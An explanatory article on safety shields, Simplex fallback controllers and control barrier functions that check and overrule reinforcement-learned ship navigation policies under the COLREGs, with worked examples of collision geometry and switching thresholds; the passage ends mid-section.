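# Safety shields and rule-based fallbacks around learned ship navigation policies

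## What must a ship do to avoid a collision, and why is a learned policy hard to trust with it?

Ships avoid collisions by following international traffic rules, which a human officer applies on almost every ship. Researchers have trained neural networks to do part of this work through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator. The trained network, called a learned policy, turns the observed situation (the ship's own speed, the positions and speeds of its neighbours) into a steering or speed command. Such a policy can do well on average and still fail in an encounter unlike those in its training. Engineers therefore add a safety layer, meaning all the components that check, correct, block or replace the policy's commands while the ship is under way. One of these components is often a fallback controller, a conventional planner that takes over when the safety layer rejects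 the policy's command. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, which the states that register ships can now use to judge such designs.

### The collision regulations

The traffic rules for ships are the COLREGs, the regulations for preventing collisions at sea that governments agreed on in 1972. The full text, printed in the US ocean agency NOAA's handbook *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, covers topics including lights and fog signals. Only a handful of the rules determine who turns when two ships in sight of each other risk colliding.

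Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line that points straight out from the side. At night it would see only the other's sternlight. The overtaking ship must keep clear until it is finally past, even if the angle between the two changes and the encounter starts to look like a crossing. Under Rule 14, two power-driven ships meeting head-on or nearly so must each turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. In a crossing, Rule 15 requires the ship with the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead.

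Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel, the ship that must keep clear, to take "early and substantial action". The other ship is the stand-on vessel, whose duties under Rule 17 change as the encounter develops. At first it must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its path. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and must do so once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

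Rule 8 requires an officer avoiding a collision to act in ample time and to alter course or speed by enough for another ship to notice by eye or on radar. A series of small corrections does not satisfy the rule. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, explain that a sharp turn serves as communication between ships and is often not the manoeuvre that saves the most energy. An unconstrained optimiser will therefore tend to make the turn smaller.

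Rule 2 applies on top of all the others. It holds the crew responsible for any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, and it allows for departures from the rules when special circumstances make them necessary to avoid immediate danger. The officer must judge when that point has come. Porathe, in the 2019 discussion paper *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, observes that the text gives no distance or time for that moment or for "early", and no number of degrees for "substantial". The closest thing to a number that he cites is a general guideline from the Nautical Institute, a professional body, to aim to pass no nearer than 2 nautical miles in the open sea and 1 in restricted waters. He doubts that better numbers would solve the problem. In dense traffic, such as the waters off Skagen at the northern tip of Denmark, giving way to one ship can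 create a conflict with the next. Local custom matters too. An officer of a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told him that the crew kept out of everyone's way, whatever the rules, because their ship was so quick and manoeuvrable.

Anyone who programs or trains a ship to obey the COLREGs has to supply the numbers the rules leave out. Researchers who have written parts of the rules as logical formulas had to do this too.

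### Measuring the danger

Navigators judge an encounter by two quantities. The distance at closest approach (DCPA) is how near the two ships will come if neither changes course or speed, and the time to closest approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to reach that point. Larsen and colleagues describe DCPA as the severity of the situation and TCPA as its urgency.

Both follow from relative motion. Let **p** be the other ship's position minus one's own, and **v** the other ship's velocity minus one's own. After a time t the separation is **p** + t**v**, whose squared length is |**p**|² + 2t(**p**·**v**) + t²|**v**|². Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the moment of closest approach, and putting that moment back into the separation gives the distance:

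TCPA = −(**p**·**v**) / |**v**|²

DCPA = |**p** + TCPA × **v**|

A negative TCPA means that the ships are already drawing apart. If **v** is zero the distance never changes and TCPA has no value.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour), and another ship, 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north of it, is heading west at 10 knots. With east as the first coordinate and north as the second, the relative position is **p** = (3, 4) and the relative velocity is **v** = (−10, 0) − (0, 12) = (−10, −12). Then **p**·**v** = −78 and |**v**|² = 244, so TCPA is 78/244 of an hour, or about 19 minutes. At that moment the separation is roughly (−0.20, 0.16), so DCPA is 0.26 nautical miles, or about 475 metres, which is far too close for two large ships in open water.

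An officer could foresee this without doing the arithmetic. Rule 7 requires the crew to assume a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship "does not appreciably change". Over the first ten minutes of this encounter, the distance falls from 5 nautical miles to 2.4, while the bearing changes by only three degrees.

The other ship is to starboard, so the northbound ship must give way. The table shows the results of different manoeuvres, assuming the other ship keeps its course and speed and the turn is instantaneous.

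| Manoeuvre of the northbound ship | DCPA (nautical miles) | Ship that crosses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | The other |
| 5° to starboard at once | 0.51 | The other |
| 40° to starboard at once | 2.17 | The other |
| 40° to starboard after 10 minutes | 1.16 | The other |
| 40° to starboard after 15 minutes | 0.66 | The other |
| 40° to port at once | 1.95 | The northbound ship |

Waiting ten minutes reduces the clearance by nearly half, which shows why the ship must act "early". In the last row, a turn to port gives almost the same distance as a turn to starboard, but it takes the ship across the other's bow, which Rule 15 requires it to avoid if it can. A controller that considers only DCPA has little basis for distinguishing the two turns.

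### How a ship moves

Real ships need time and a lot of room to turn or stop. The International Maritime Organization's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability* set limits for ships of 100 metres and over, and for chemical tankers and gas carriers of any length. With the rudder hard over, a ship should travel no more than 4.5 ship lengths along its old course before its heading has changed by 90 degrees. With 10 degrees of rudder, it should travel no more than 2.5 lengths before its heading has changed by 10 degrees. After an order for full astern, it should stop within 15 lengths, though the flag state may allow a very heavy ship up to 20.

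For a ship 300 metres long, these limits are 1,350 metres, 750 metres and 4,500 metres. At 12 knots, the ship covers 750 metres in about two minutes. The 4,500-metre stopping distance is 2.4 nautical miles, the whole gap between the ships after ten minutes in the example above. The limits apply to trials in calm, deep, open water.

Most large ships also cannot move sideways on command. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JaxNaviSim*, a simulator built from a year of recorded traffic in the Singapore Strait, note that a propeller and rudder can only push a ship forward and turn it, while currents also carry it sideways. Engineers call such a ship underactuated because it has fewer independent controls than directions in which it can move. Some ships have bow thrusters to push them sideways, but Larsen and colleagues leave these out of their model, partly because they lose effectiveness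 at higher speeds. *A Review of Ship Path Planning for Autonomous Navigation* (2026) stresses that underactuation, inertia and delayed steering can make it impossible for a ship to follow a path that is free of collisions on the chart. A safety layer has to account for these limits too, because by the time a command is visibly dangerous, the ship may have needed a different command several minutes earlier.

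### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

A learned policy starts as a neural network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025), the network receives eleven numbers: the ship's own speed and turning rate, the distance, direction, speed and relative heading of one other ship, and the distance and direction of a goal, with each angle entered as a sine and a cosine. It outputs two, a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration. A simulator applies these for 15 seconds and calculates both ships' new positions. The cycle repeats for up to 80 steps, or twenty minutes.

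After each step, a formula called the reward function returns a score. In this study the ship earns reward for making progress towards the goal and for reaching it, and loses reward for breaking a give-way rule, for letting the protected zones around the two ships (circles of 900 metres radius) overlap, and for lesser faults such as heavy use of the controls. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs many encounters and compares the total score that followed each action with the score it had estimated for that situation. It then makes small adjustments to the weights so that actions which beat the estimate become more likely. Müller and colleagues run this training for 20 million steps. Nobody programs the ship to turn to starboard, so it learns to do so only if the turn scores well.

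What the algorithm maximises is an expected total:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number slightly below one (0.99 in this study) that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over the encounters the simulator generates. The traffic rules enter the formula only through the rewards. Larsen and colleagues judged the COLREGs too ambiguous to implement explicitly, so as a stand-in they subtracted from the reward a collision risk index based largely on DCPA and TCPA.

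A high average reward does not guarantee that a policy avoids collisions. Under the reward that Pham and colleagues used, before scaling, a policy earns 200 points for arriving and loses 20 for each ten-second step in which the hulls overlap. Ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, a policy that always arrives but overlaps another ship for a single step in one voyage out of twenty averages 199 points. A policy that never collides with anything but fails to arrive in one voyage out of a hundred averages 198. The training algorithm, working as designed, will pick the policy that collides because its average is higher.

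A heavier penalty would reverse that choice, and designers do tune penalties. This still does not ensure safety in every encounter, because training optimises an average over simulated encounters, and dangerous ones are rare. Twenty million training steps make about 250,000 full-length encounters, so a configuration that arises once in 100,000 encounters appears two or three times and barely changes the network's weights. In situations that never appeared, the network extrapolates, and no penalty has corrected its output. Very heavy penalties also tend to produce overcautious policies that stay away from traffic and do not reach their destinations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues write in *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making* that punishments and negative rewards prevent some unsafe actions but "do not solve the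 problem entirely". Their own method, which builds risk assessment into the learning, avoided collision in 91.3% of cases during training.

### What goes wrong without a safety layer

Müller and colleagues measured how often a reward-trained policy obeys the give-way rules when nothing checks its commands. They made the test fairly easy by using only two power-driven ships on the open sea, with no land, and having the other ship follow the rules. They also tuned the training settings over 90 runs to get the strongest baseline they could. They counted the ship as obeying if, once an encounter had lasted a minute, it turned by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and was off its collision course within 150 seconds.

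The baseline policy complied in 95.7% of 10,000 random scenarios. That figure overstates how well the policy gives way, because no give-way duty arose in about four out of five scenarios and the formula counts those as compliant. Where a duty did arise, the policy met it 78.3% of the time. A common failure was to continue towards the goal without attempting a manoeuvre, at the risk of a collision.

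The researchers then tested the policy on adversarial scenarios, which a search algorithm had built to provoke violations. The algorithm chose how the other ship moved, but only in ways that met that ship's own obligations. Compliance fell to 35.9%. When the researchers included such scenarios in training, the new policies complied in about 90% of the random encounters that required it and about 72% of the adversarial ones. The adversarial set came from the new policies' own training pool, so the comparison with 35.9% favours them somewhat. The new policies also reached their goal less often in the random scenarios, about 45% of the time compared with 75% for the baseline.

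A ship that turns 18 degrees instead of 20 commits a breach in this study but may still pass safely. The failures still matter, because meeting one rule-abiding ship in open water is about as easy as the problem gets. Better training greatly reduced the failure rate, but it remained far higher than a shipowner could accept.

Crowded water is harder for learned policies. Pham and colleagues tested them on simulated cargo ships and tankers travelling through four groups of Singapore anchorages among recorded traffic. They started from a network that imitates recorded tracks, then improved it by reinforcement learning with the reward described above. Arrivals, which earned the largest reward, rose by between 1.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Collisions hardly changed, and the improved policies still hit another ship in 21% to 46% of voyages, depending on the area. The simulated ships move in a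 simplified way and the recorded ones do not react, so these rates don't predict how often real vessels would collide.

### Opaque, non-deterministic, adaptive

People who distrust a neural network on the bridge may have any of three complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A system is opaque if nobody can explain, from its internal structure, why it gave a particular output. Going by its published dimensions, the network in Müller and colleagues' study has around 150,000 weights. An inspector could read all of them without finding one that corresponds to Rule 15.

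A system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input. Trained neural networks mostly are not, despite their reputation. Once engineers freeze the weights after training, a network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and the same input normally yields the same command. The randomness comes from sampling during training, when the policy draws each action at random from a range of candidates so that it can learn by trial and error. On board, engineers can have it take the centre of the range every time. The imitation policy of Pham and colleagues starts each decision from random noise, so repeatable behaviour requires fixing that noise. The network of Müller and colleagues has a memory, so the same input must include the same past observations as well as the current one. Hardware can also matter, and Pham and colleagues do not assume identical results on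 different models of graphics processor.

Variation between training runs is a separate issue. When Pham and colleagues used PPO to train a policy from scratch three times, changing only the random seed, it reached its goal in 34% of voyages on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Most of that spread must come from differences between the three networks, each of which could be frozen and run repeatably. Approval would therefore have to apply to a particular set of weights, not to the training procedure that produced it.

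An adaptive system keeps changing after deployment, for instance by learning from its own voyages. Porathe sees the appeal of a system that gains experience over the years as a junior officer does, but doubts that the IMO would accept one that was not certified and did not behave in a precisely predetermined way. Freezing the weights removes this difficulty, but any later retraining produces a new policy to assess.

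A frozen network that runs without sampling is therefore not adaptive and, in normal operation, is deterministic. It is still opaque, which limits what testing can show. A tester can repeat an encounter and get the same manoeuvre each time, but nothing in the network's structure gives the tester reason to expect a sensible manoeuvre when the other ship is 200 metres further east. The tester also cannot try every situation. The eleven inputs in Müller and colleagues' study describe eight independent quantities, and ten values of each make 100 million situations with a single other ship, not counting the different ways each situation could have developed. Müller and colleagues point to a safeguard around the deployed policy as the way to guarantee compliance at all times. Such a safeguard can let the policy choose only among actions already checked as safe, correct its command, or switch to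 another controller.

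## How can a safety layer overrule a learned policy in time?

Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor guide to when the safety layer should step in, because a large ship needs so much room to turn or stop. Designers instead have the layer check at regular intervals whether the ship will still have a safe way out if the policy stays in control until the next check. Most of the theory comes from work on aircraft and robots.

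### The Simplex architecture

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment and upgrade control software while the equipment was running. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a simpler, trusted baseline controller. A decision module monitors the situation and chooses which one is in control. On a ship, the learned navigation policy is the advanced controller and the fallback controller is the baseline.

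Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the usual switching rule, in which the baseline controller takes over if the machine could leave its region of safe operation within the next update period. Engineers have to certify the decision module and the baseline beforehand, but the advanced controller may contain bugs. Machines with several levels of control may need several such switches. The study's small rover, for example, turned back to its last charging station when its battery ran low, but it was certain to get there only if the steering software switched to its own baseline at the same moment, because only that baseline kept within the energy budget.

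F-16 fighter jets have carried a system of this type since 2014, though it overrules a human pilot instead of a learned policy. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system then rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

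The designers of that system deliberately made it intervene late, so that it would act only after an alert pilot would already have done so. They set the limit at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Late intervention suits a ship less well, because the COLREGs require early action and there may be no alert officer to take it before the system does.

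### Masking and correcting

Switching replaces the policy's command with one that may have nothing to do with it. Two other methods interfere less.

In a method called masking, a shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose a policy assigns 60% probability to holding course, 30% to turning 20 degrees to starboard and 10% to turning 40 degrees. If the safety check rules out holding course, the shield sets that probability to zero and rescales the other two to 75% and 25%, so that they add up to 100%. Masking suits policies that choose from a short list of actions.

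A safety filter corrects a continuous command by as little as possible. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise |u − u_policy| over all commands u that pass the safety check

If the policy commands a turn of 5 degrees to starboard and only turns of 20 degrees or more are safe, the filter changes this to 20 degrees to starboard, the nearest safe command. But the nearest safe command may break the traffic rules. If the policy had commanded 5 degrees to port, the filter might have changed this to 20 degrees to port, unless its designer had also included the traffic rules in the check. Designers can write the check as a control barrier function, which limits how fast the ship may approach danger, or as a predictive safety filter, which computes a safe continuation.

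The methods differ in what the designer has to work out about the vessel.

| Method | What happens to an unsafe command | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | The fallback's command replaces it | A fallback controller, and a way to tell from which situations it can keep the ship safe |
| Masking | The policy cannot choose it | A fast check of every action on the list, and enough safe actions left for the policy to choose well |
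| Minimal correction | The nearest safe command replaces it | An invariant set or a safe end state, and a model of how each change in the command alters the ship's motion |

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) stress in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that all three need a model of the ship and its surroundings that accounts for every relevant uncertainty. Beyond that, switching requires the least, because the designer has to understand only one good response. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fail-safe controller the only feasible replacement when there is too little time to work out the whole set of safe actions.

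Krasowski and colleagues also compared the methods in simulation, on a pendulum and a small quadrotor drone, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. Every protected policy stayed safe throughout training, while the unprotected ones broke the drone's safety limits. Replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones earned a higher average reward than masking or correcting them. Neither task involved traffic, so the ranking may not hold for ships. When obstacles move, the safe end state that a predictive filter relies on can change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to handle this and keep the safety guarantee.

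Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands and give the fallback more weight as danger grows. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that conflicting commands can then cancel out. On a ship, an equal blend of 20 degrees to port and 20 degrees to starboard would be a command to go straight ahead, which neither controller chose.

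### Why the vessel stays safe

The guarantee behind all these methods depends on distinguishing a vehicle that is unharmed now from one that can stay unharmed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no brakes can stop it in time. A ship that needs 4,500 metres to stop is in the same position if its channel is too narrow to turn in and is blocked 2,000 metres ahead.

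Designers therefore look for an invariant set, a smaller set of situations in which the vessel can always stay safe. For a Simplex design this means that the fallback can keep the vessel inside the set indefinitely, whatever disturbances occur within the assumed bounds. Let x be the situation at one check, u the command, w the disturbance (wind, current, an unexpected move by another ship) and f(x, u, w) the situation at the next check. A set S of safe situations is invariant under the fallback if, for every x in S and every w within the bounds,

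f(x, fallback(x), w) is in S.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. The vessel is in S when the system takes command.
2. At each check, the decision module accepts the policy's command u only if f(x, u, w) is in S for every w within the bounds.
3. If the module rejects the command, the fallback steers, and by the definition of S the next situation is in S too.

A vessel that is in S at one check is therefore in S at the next, whichever controller steers. Since the vessel started in S, it follows by induction that it is in S at every check. This proof makes no assumption about how the policy chose its command, so it would hold for a badly trained network or one that produced random numbers. The designer must also rule out a collision between two checks.

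A late check undermines step 2, because the module has shown the command to be safe only until the scheduled time of that check, and the policy is still steering after it. A wrong model undermines steps 2 and 3, because f then does not describe the actual ship. Step 3 also fails if the fallback cannot keep the ship safe, for instance when a third vessel blocks its turn, because S was then never invariant. Step 1 fails if someone switches the system on during a close encounter.

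Other ships make the bounds on w hard to choose. If the designer assumes that they may do anything, S contains almost no situations near traffic. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often settle for a weaker guarantee that doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by others as failures.

### A worked example

Suppose that a ship's fallback manoeuvre avoids another vessel as long as it begins at a range of at least 600 metres. The vessels close at 10 metres per second, the module checks every 10 seconds, and the measured range may be wrong by 50 metres. (The numbers are invented.) If the module leaves the policy in command, it cannot change its mind for 10 seconds, during which the vessels close by another 100 metres. The lowest reading at which it can safely do this is

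600 m + (10 m/s × 10 s) + 50 m = 750 m.

The fallback must take over while the true range is at least 600 metres. The reading can be up to 50 metres too high, and the range can shrink by up to 100 metres between checks, so the module has to switch at any reading below 750 metres. At a reading of 740, the true range could be 590 metres by the next check, which is too close. At a reading of 760, it will still be at least 610 metres, so the module can wait.

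The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the borderline case, where the reading is exactly 750 metres and the policy is left in control.

| What happens | Lowest possible range when the fallback starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 600 m | Just enough |
| The module misses one check | 500 m | 100 m short |
| The range error is really 120 m | 530 m | 70 m short |
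| The vessels close at 13 m/s | 570 m | At least 30 m short |
| The manoeuvre really needs 700 m | 600 m | 100 m short |
| A third vessel blocks the turn | 600 m | No range is enough |

Checking more often, once every second, shortens the switching range to 660 metres. Computing time need not prevent this if engineers do the hard analysis at the design stage. The decision module that Jäger and colleagues built for a ground robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, during which the two vessels would close by about four centimetres. It was that fast because they had already mapped the situations from which the fallback could recover. Working this out on board takes far longer, and a check that overruns its time slot compromises the guarantee.

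A switch can come early enough to prevent a collision but too late to comply with the COLREGs. At 750 metres, the vessels are 75 seconds apart. If the policy should have given way several minutes earlier, it has already broken Rule 16, and a switch timed by this calculation would not have prevented that.

### Checking the fallback as it goes

The example assumes that somebody has proved the 600-metre manoeuvre works. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for building a trusted baseline for machines with complicated dynamics. They replaced the advance proof with checks during operation.

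In their design, the advanced controller proposes a command and the baseline extends it into a complete plan. The decision module simulates this plan and accepts it only if every step is safe and the last command can continue forever without harm, as when a drone has landed. The module stores an accepted plan and carries out its first command. If the next plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan. Suppose a ship's stored plan is to hold course for ten seconds and then turn 40 degrees to starboard. If no acceptable plan replaces it within those ten seconds, the ship turns.

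The proof is the same induction, with "the module holds a safe plan" in place of "the vessel is in S". It requires a safe plan at the start and a decision module that never accepts an unsafe one. The argument holds even if both controllers are wrong, and a late check no longer breaks it because the vessel can follow the stored plan in the meantime. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model. It also doesn't ensure progress, since a module that rejected every new plan would satisfy it too. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the advanced controller keeps full command. Its commands must always leave a safe plan available, the baseline controller must find one whenever it exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

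Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, twelve robots crossed a circle using controllers that the researchers had deliberately weakened. The module rejected ten plans, and all the robots reached the opposite side while staying at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In the other, groups of F-16s flew towards a common centre. The baseline was a set of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which the researchers extended to larger groups. They set the minimum separation at 1,500 feet.

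| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The smaller figure for four aircraft is an improvement, because they passed safely with much less deviation from their routes.

These are strong results for controllers that were known to be faulty, but the traffic was unusually cooperative. A single decision module checked the plans of all the vehicles together, so no vehicle outside its control could do something unexpected. Simulation speed could also be a problem. On a laptop, the flight simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If it handled fifteen aircraft one after another, it could predict only about seven seconds of flight within the two-second control cycle. Ships move slowly enough to allow much more time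 for each check, but their movements must also be predicted further ahead.

### Handing control back

In the original Simplex architecture, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until a person turned it back on, which would be inconvenient on a long voyage. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for returning control, called reverse switching, and a way to retrain the neural network to make it less likely to repeat its mistake.

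Their main test used a simulated rover among fixed obstacles. Its switching rule has the same form as the 750-metre sum. The fallback brakes if the next step would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than the sum of a safety distance, the braking distance and a margin for the sensors, which is 0.41 metres at top speed. The threshold for returning control to the policy also includes the distance the rover can cover in five time steps, for a total of 0.81 metres. The gap between the two thresholds stops control from switching back and forth. In the ship example, a similar gap would return control to the policy at 1,150 metres.

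Rapid swapping, which engineers call chatter, wears out machinery and makes the ride uncomfortable. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with switching and recommend minimal correction as the smoother method. Jäger and colleagues find that corrections can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set turn the constraint on and off. At sea, chatter could also break the rules, because Rule 8 forbids a series of small alterations. It would be safer for a ship to latch the fallback, so that the fallback keeps command until a separate release condition is met. The F-16 system does this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground. A ship's release condition could be that the other vessel is finally past.

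Retraining worked well in the rover test. While the fallback was driving, the network kept outputting commands that were not carried out, and the training algorithm penalised those that would have triggered a switch. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 of the runs. They then tested the network without its safety layer. It made a move that would have triggered a switch in 100 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in 8 afterwards, while the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. In a second test, a simulated artificial pancreas with a deliberately under-trained network, unrecoverable insulin doses occurred in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

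Protection during training can make a policy less safe if it never learns that its commands were unsafe. Phan and colleagues trained some pendulum controllers only on the safe commands that had replaced their own. Without this protection, these controllers produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained with a penalty for unsafe proposals produced none. Adding a penalty also helped in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, where it raised the reward and reduced the number of interventions.

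The induction argument would still hold if the network were retrained on board a ship, because the argument does not depend on the network. Retraining might invalidate the system's approval, however, since the policy would then be adaptive.

None of these systems was a ship. The rover's obstacles stood still, the robots and aircraft shared one decision module, and all of the vehicles responded far faster than a loaded tanker. The studies show that the logic works when its assumptions hold, but they provide little evidence about how often those assumptions would hold in traffic.

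### Capability and authority

Researchers still recommend this arrangement for much larger learned systems. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose neural networks. After design, testing and formal verification, they add Simplex as the layer that operates while the machine is running. They choose it because it separates capability from authority. The network can propose any command, but its commands reach the machine only while the conditions for trusting it hold.

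A combined design would use a shield to block or change a single unacceptable action, and would switch to the fallback when the system's assumptions failed, for example when the sensors became too uncertain. On a ship, the shield might block a turn across another vessel's bow, and the switch might take the policy out of command in heavy radar clutter.

Zheng and colleagues also insist that a threshold estimated from tests is not a formal guarantee. If the 600 metres in the example came from sea trials, the figure would describe how the ship behaved with the load and weather of those trials. To use it in the proof, the designer would still have to show that the manoeuvre needs no more than 600 metres in any conditions in which the system may operate.

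## How does a control barrier function correct a steering command?

A control barrier function (CBF) reduces the safety check to one number, h. The designer chooses a formula that makes h positive while the vessel is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter limits how fast a command may lower h, and replaces any command that breaks this limit with the nearest permitted one. Finding that command takes a few milliseconds at most on a desktop computer, which is easily fast enough for steering a ship. Choosing the formula is the hard part. A formula that measures only the distance to an obstacle works for a robot that can immediately move in any direction, but for a ship, h can stay positive even when no rudder order can prevent a collision.

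### The limit on how fast h may fall

The safe set contains every situation x for which h(x) ≥ 0. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −k h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and k is a positive rate constant that the designer chooses. Far from danger, h is large, so the condition lets it fall quickly. As h nears zero, it can fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it cannot fall at all. If h always fell at the fastest allowed rate, it would follow h(0)e^(−kt), which approaches zero without reaching it. This is the continuous-time version of the invariance argument for the Simplex architecture.

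With this condition as the safety check, the filter's search for the nearest safe command u becomes:

minimise |u − u_policy|²
subject to dh/dt ≥ −k h, with u within the limits of the rudder and engine

This is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. The constraints are linear because, in the usual ship models, each part of the command adds to dh/dt in proportion to its size. Each additional ship adds a constraint. If the policy's command already meets all the constraints, the filter does not change it.

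The argument fails if no command meets the constraints. A formula therefore counts as a control barrier function only if, in every situation in the safe set, at least one command within the vessel's limits satisfies the condition. Proving this property for a real vessel is much harder than writing down a plausible h.

### An obstacle 300 metres ahead

Suppose a vessel is making 5 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 300 metres ahead and must stay at least 200 metres from the obstacle's centre. The most common choice of h is the squared distance minus the squared safety radius:

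h = 300² − 200² = 50,000 m²

With k = 0.02 per second, h may fall by at most 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 m² per second. If the vessel closes at c metres per second, h falls at 2 × 300 × c = 600c m² per second. The maximum permitted closing speed is therefore 1,000/600, or about 1.67 metres per second.

The vessel is closing on the obstacle at a speed of 5, three times the allowed rate. If it keeps its speed and heads at an angle θ to the line to the obstacle, it closes at 5 cos θ. The condition then requires cos θ to be no more than one third, so the vessel must head at least about 71 degrees off that line.

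The barrier condition starts to restrict the steering command about 570 metres from the obstacle and tightens as the vessel gets closer, so a vessel with a working filter would not normally still be pointing at the obstacle at 300 metres.

| Distance to the obstacle's centre | Permitted closing speed | Smallest angle off the line at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 5.33 m/s | None |
| 570 m | 5.00 m/s | 0° |
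| 500 m | 4.20 m/s | 33° |
| 400 m | 3.00 m/s | 53° |
| 300 m | 1.67 m/s | 71° |
| 250 m | 0.90 m/s | 80° |
| 200 m | 0 | 90° |

The rate constant k determines how early the filter acts. With k = 0.06 it would start changing the course at 300 metres, and with k = 0.01 at about 1,040 metres. A designer who wants the "early" action of Rule 16 has to choose a smaller k, which makes the filter interfere with the policy more often.

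This formula gives the same value for 71 degrees to port and 71 degrees to starboard, so the nearest permitted command may again be a turn to the wrong side under the COLREGs.

### Why a ship cannot follow these corrections

The angles in the table assume that the vessel can change heading as soon as the filter commands it. To stay within the limit, the vessel would have to turn about 25 degrees in the first ten seconds after the condition starts to bind. In *Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions*, Lee (2026) simulates a 320-metre tanker with a steering lag of about 100 seconds. On those figures, ten seconds of full rudder turn the tanker by less than half a degree.

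Slowing down does not help much either. Suppose the vessel in the example is 300 metres from the obstacle's centre, heading straight for it, and can slow by 0.05 metres per second every second. It needs 67 seconds to slow from 5 to 1.67 metres per second and covers 222 metres in that time, which leaves it 78 metres from the centre.

The rate at which the distance changes depends on the vessel's speed and heading, and neither changes instantly when the rudder moves. If h is based on distance alone, the rudder does not appear in dh/dt, so the quadratic program cannot use it.

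The more serious fault is that h stays positive for too long. Suppose the vessel's tightest turning circle has a radius of 250 metres, which at 5 metres per second means turning a little over one degree per second. If it puts the rudder hard over at 300 metres, its closest approach to the centre is

√(300² + 250²) − 250 ≈ 141 m

which is 59 metres inside the safety radius. It had to start the turn by 374 metres. At 300 metres h is still 50,000, although the vessel has already lost its last chance to turn clear. The set of situations with h ≥ 0 is not an invariant set for this vessel.

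Some designers keep the distance as h, differentiate it twice so that the turn rate appears, and then constrain h and its rate of change together. This is a higher-order barrier. Trende and Ögren (2026), in *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat*, point out that many such designs respect the vessel's turning limits only through parameter tuning. Their method, like several others for ships, builds the vessel's turning ability into h itself.

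### Two turning circles

Lee, Park and Kim (2025), in *Efficient COLREGs-Compliant Collision Avoidance using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Function*, start from the idea that a ship can still avoid an obstacle if its tightest turning circle stays clear of it. They use two barriers, one for a circle to starboard and one for a circle to port:

h_starboard = (distance from the starboard circle's centre to the other ship)² − (safety radius + turning radius)²

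h_port = (distance from the port circle's centre to the other ship)² − (safety radius + turning radius)²

The safety radius combines the zones around the two ships. Each circle's centre lies directly abeam of the ship, one turning radius away.

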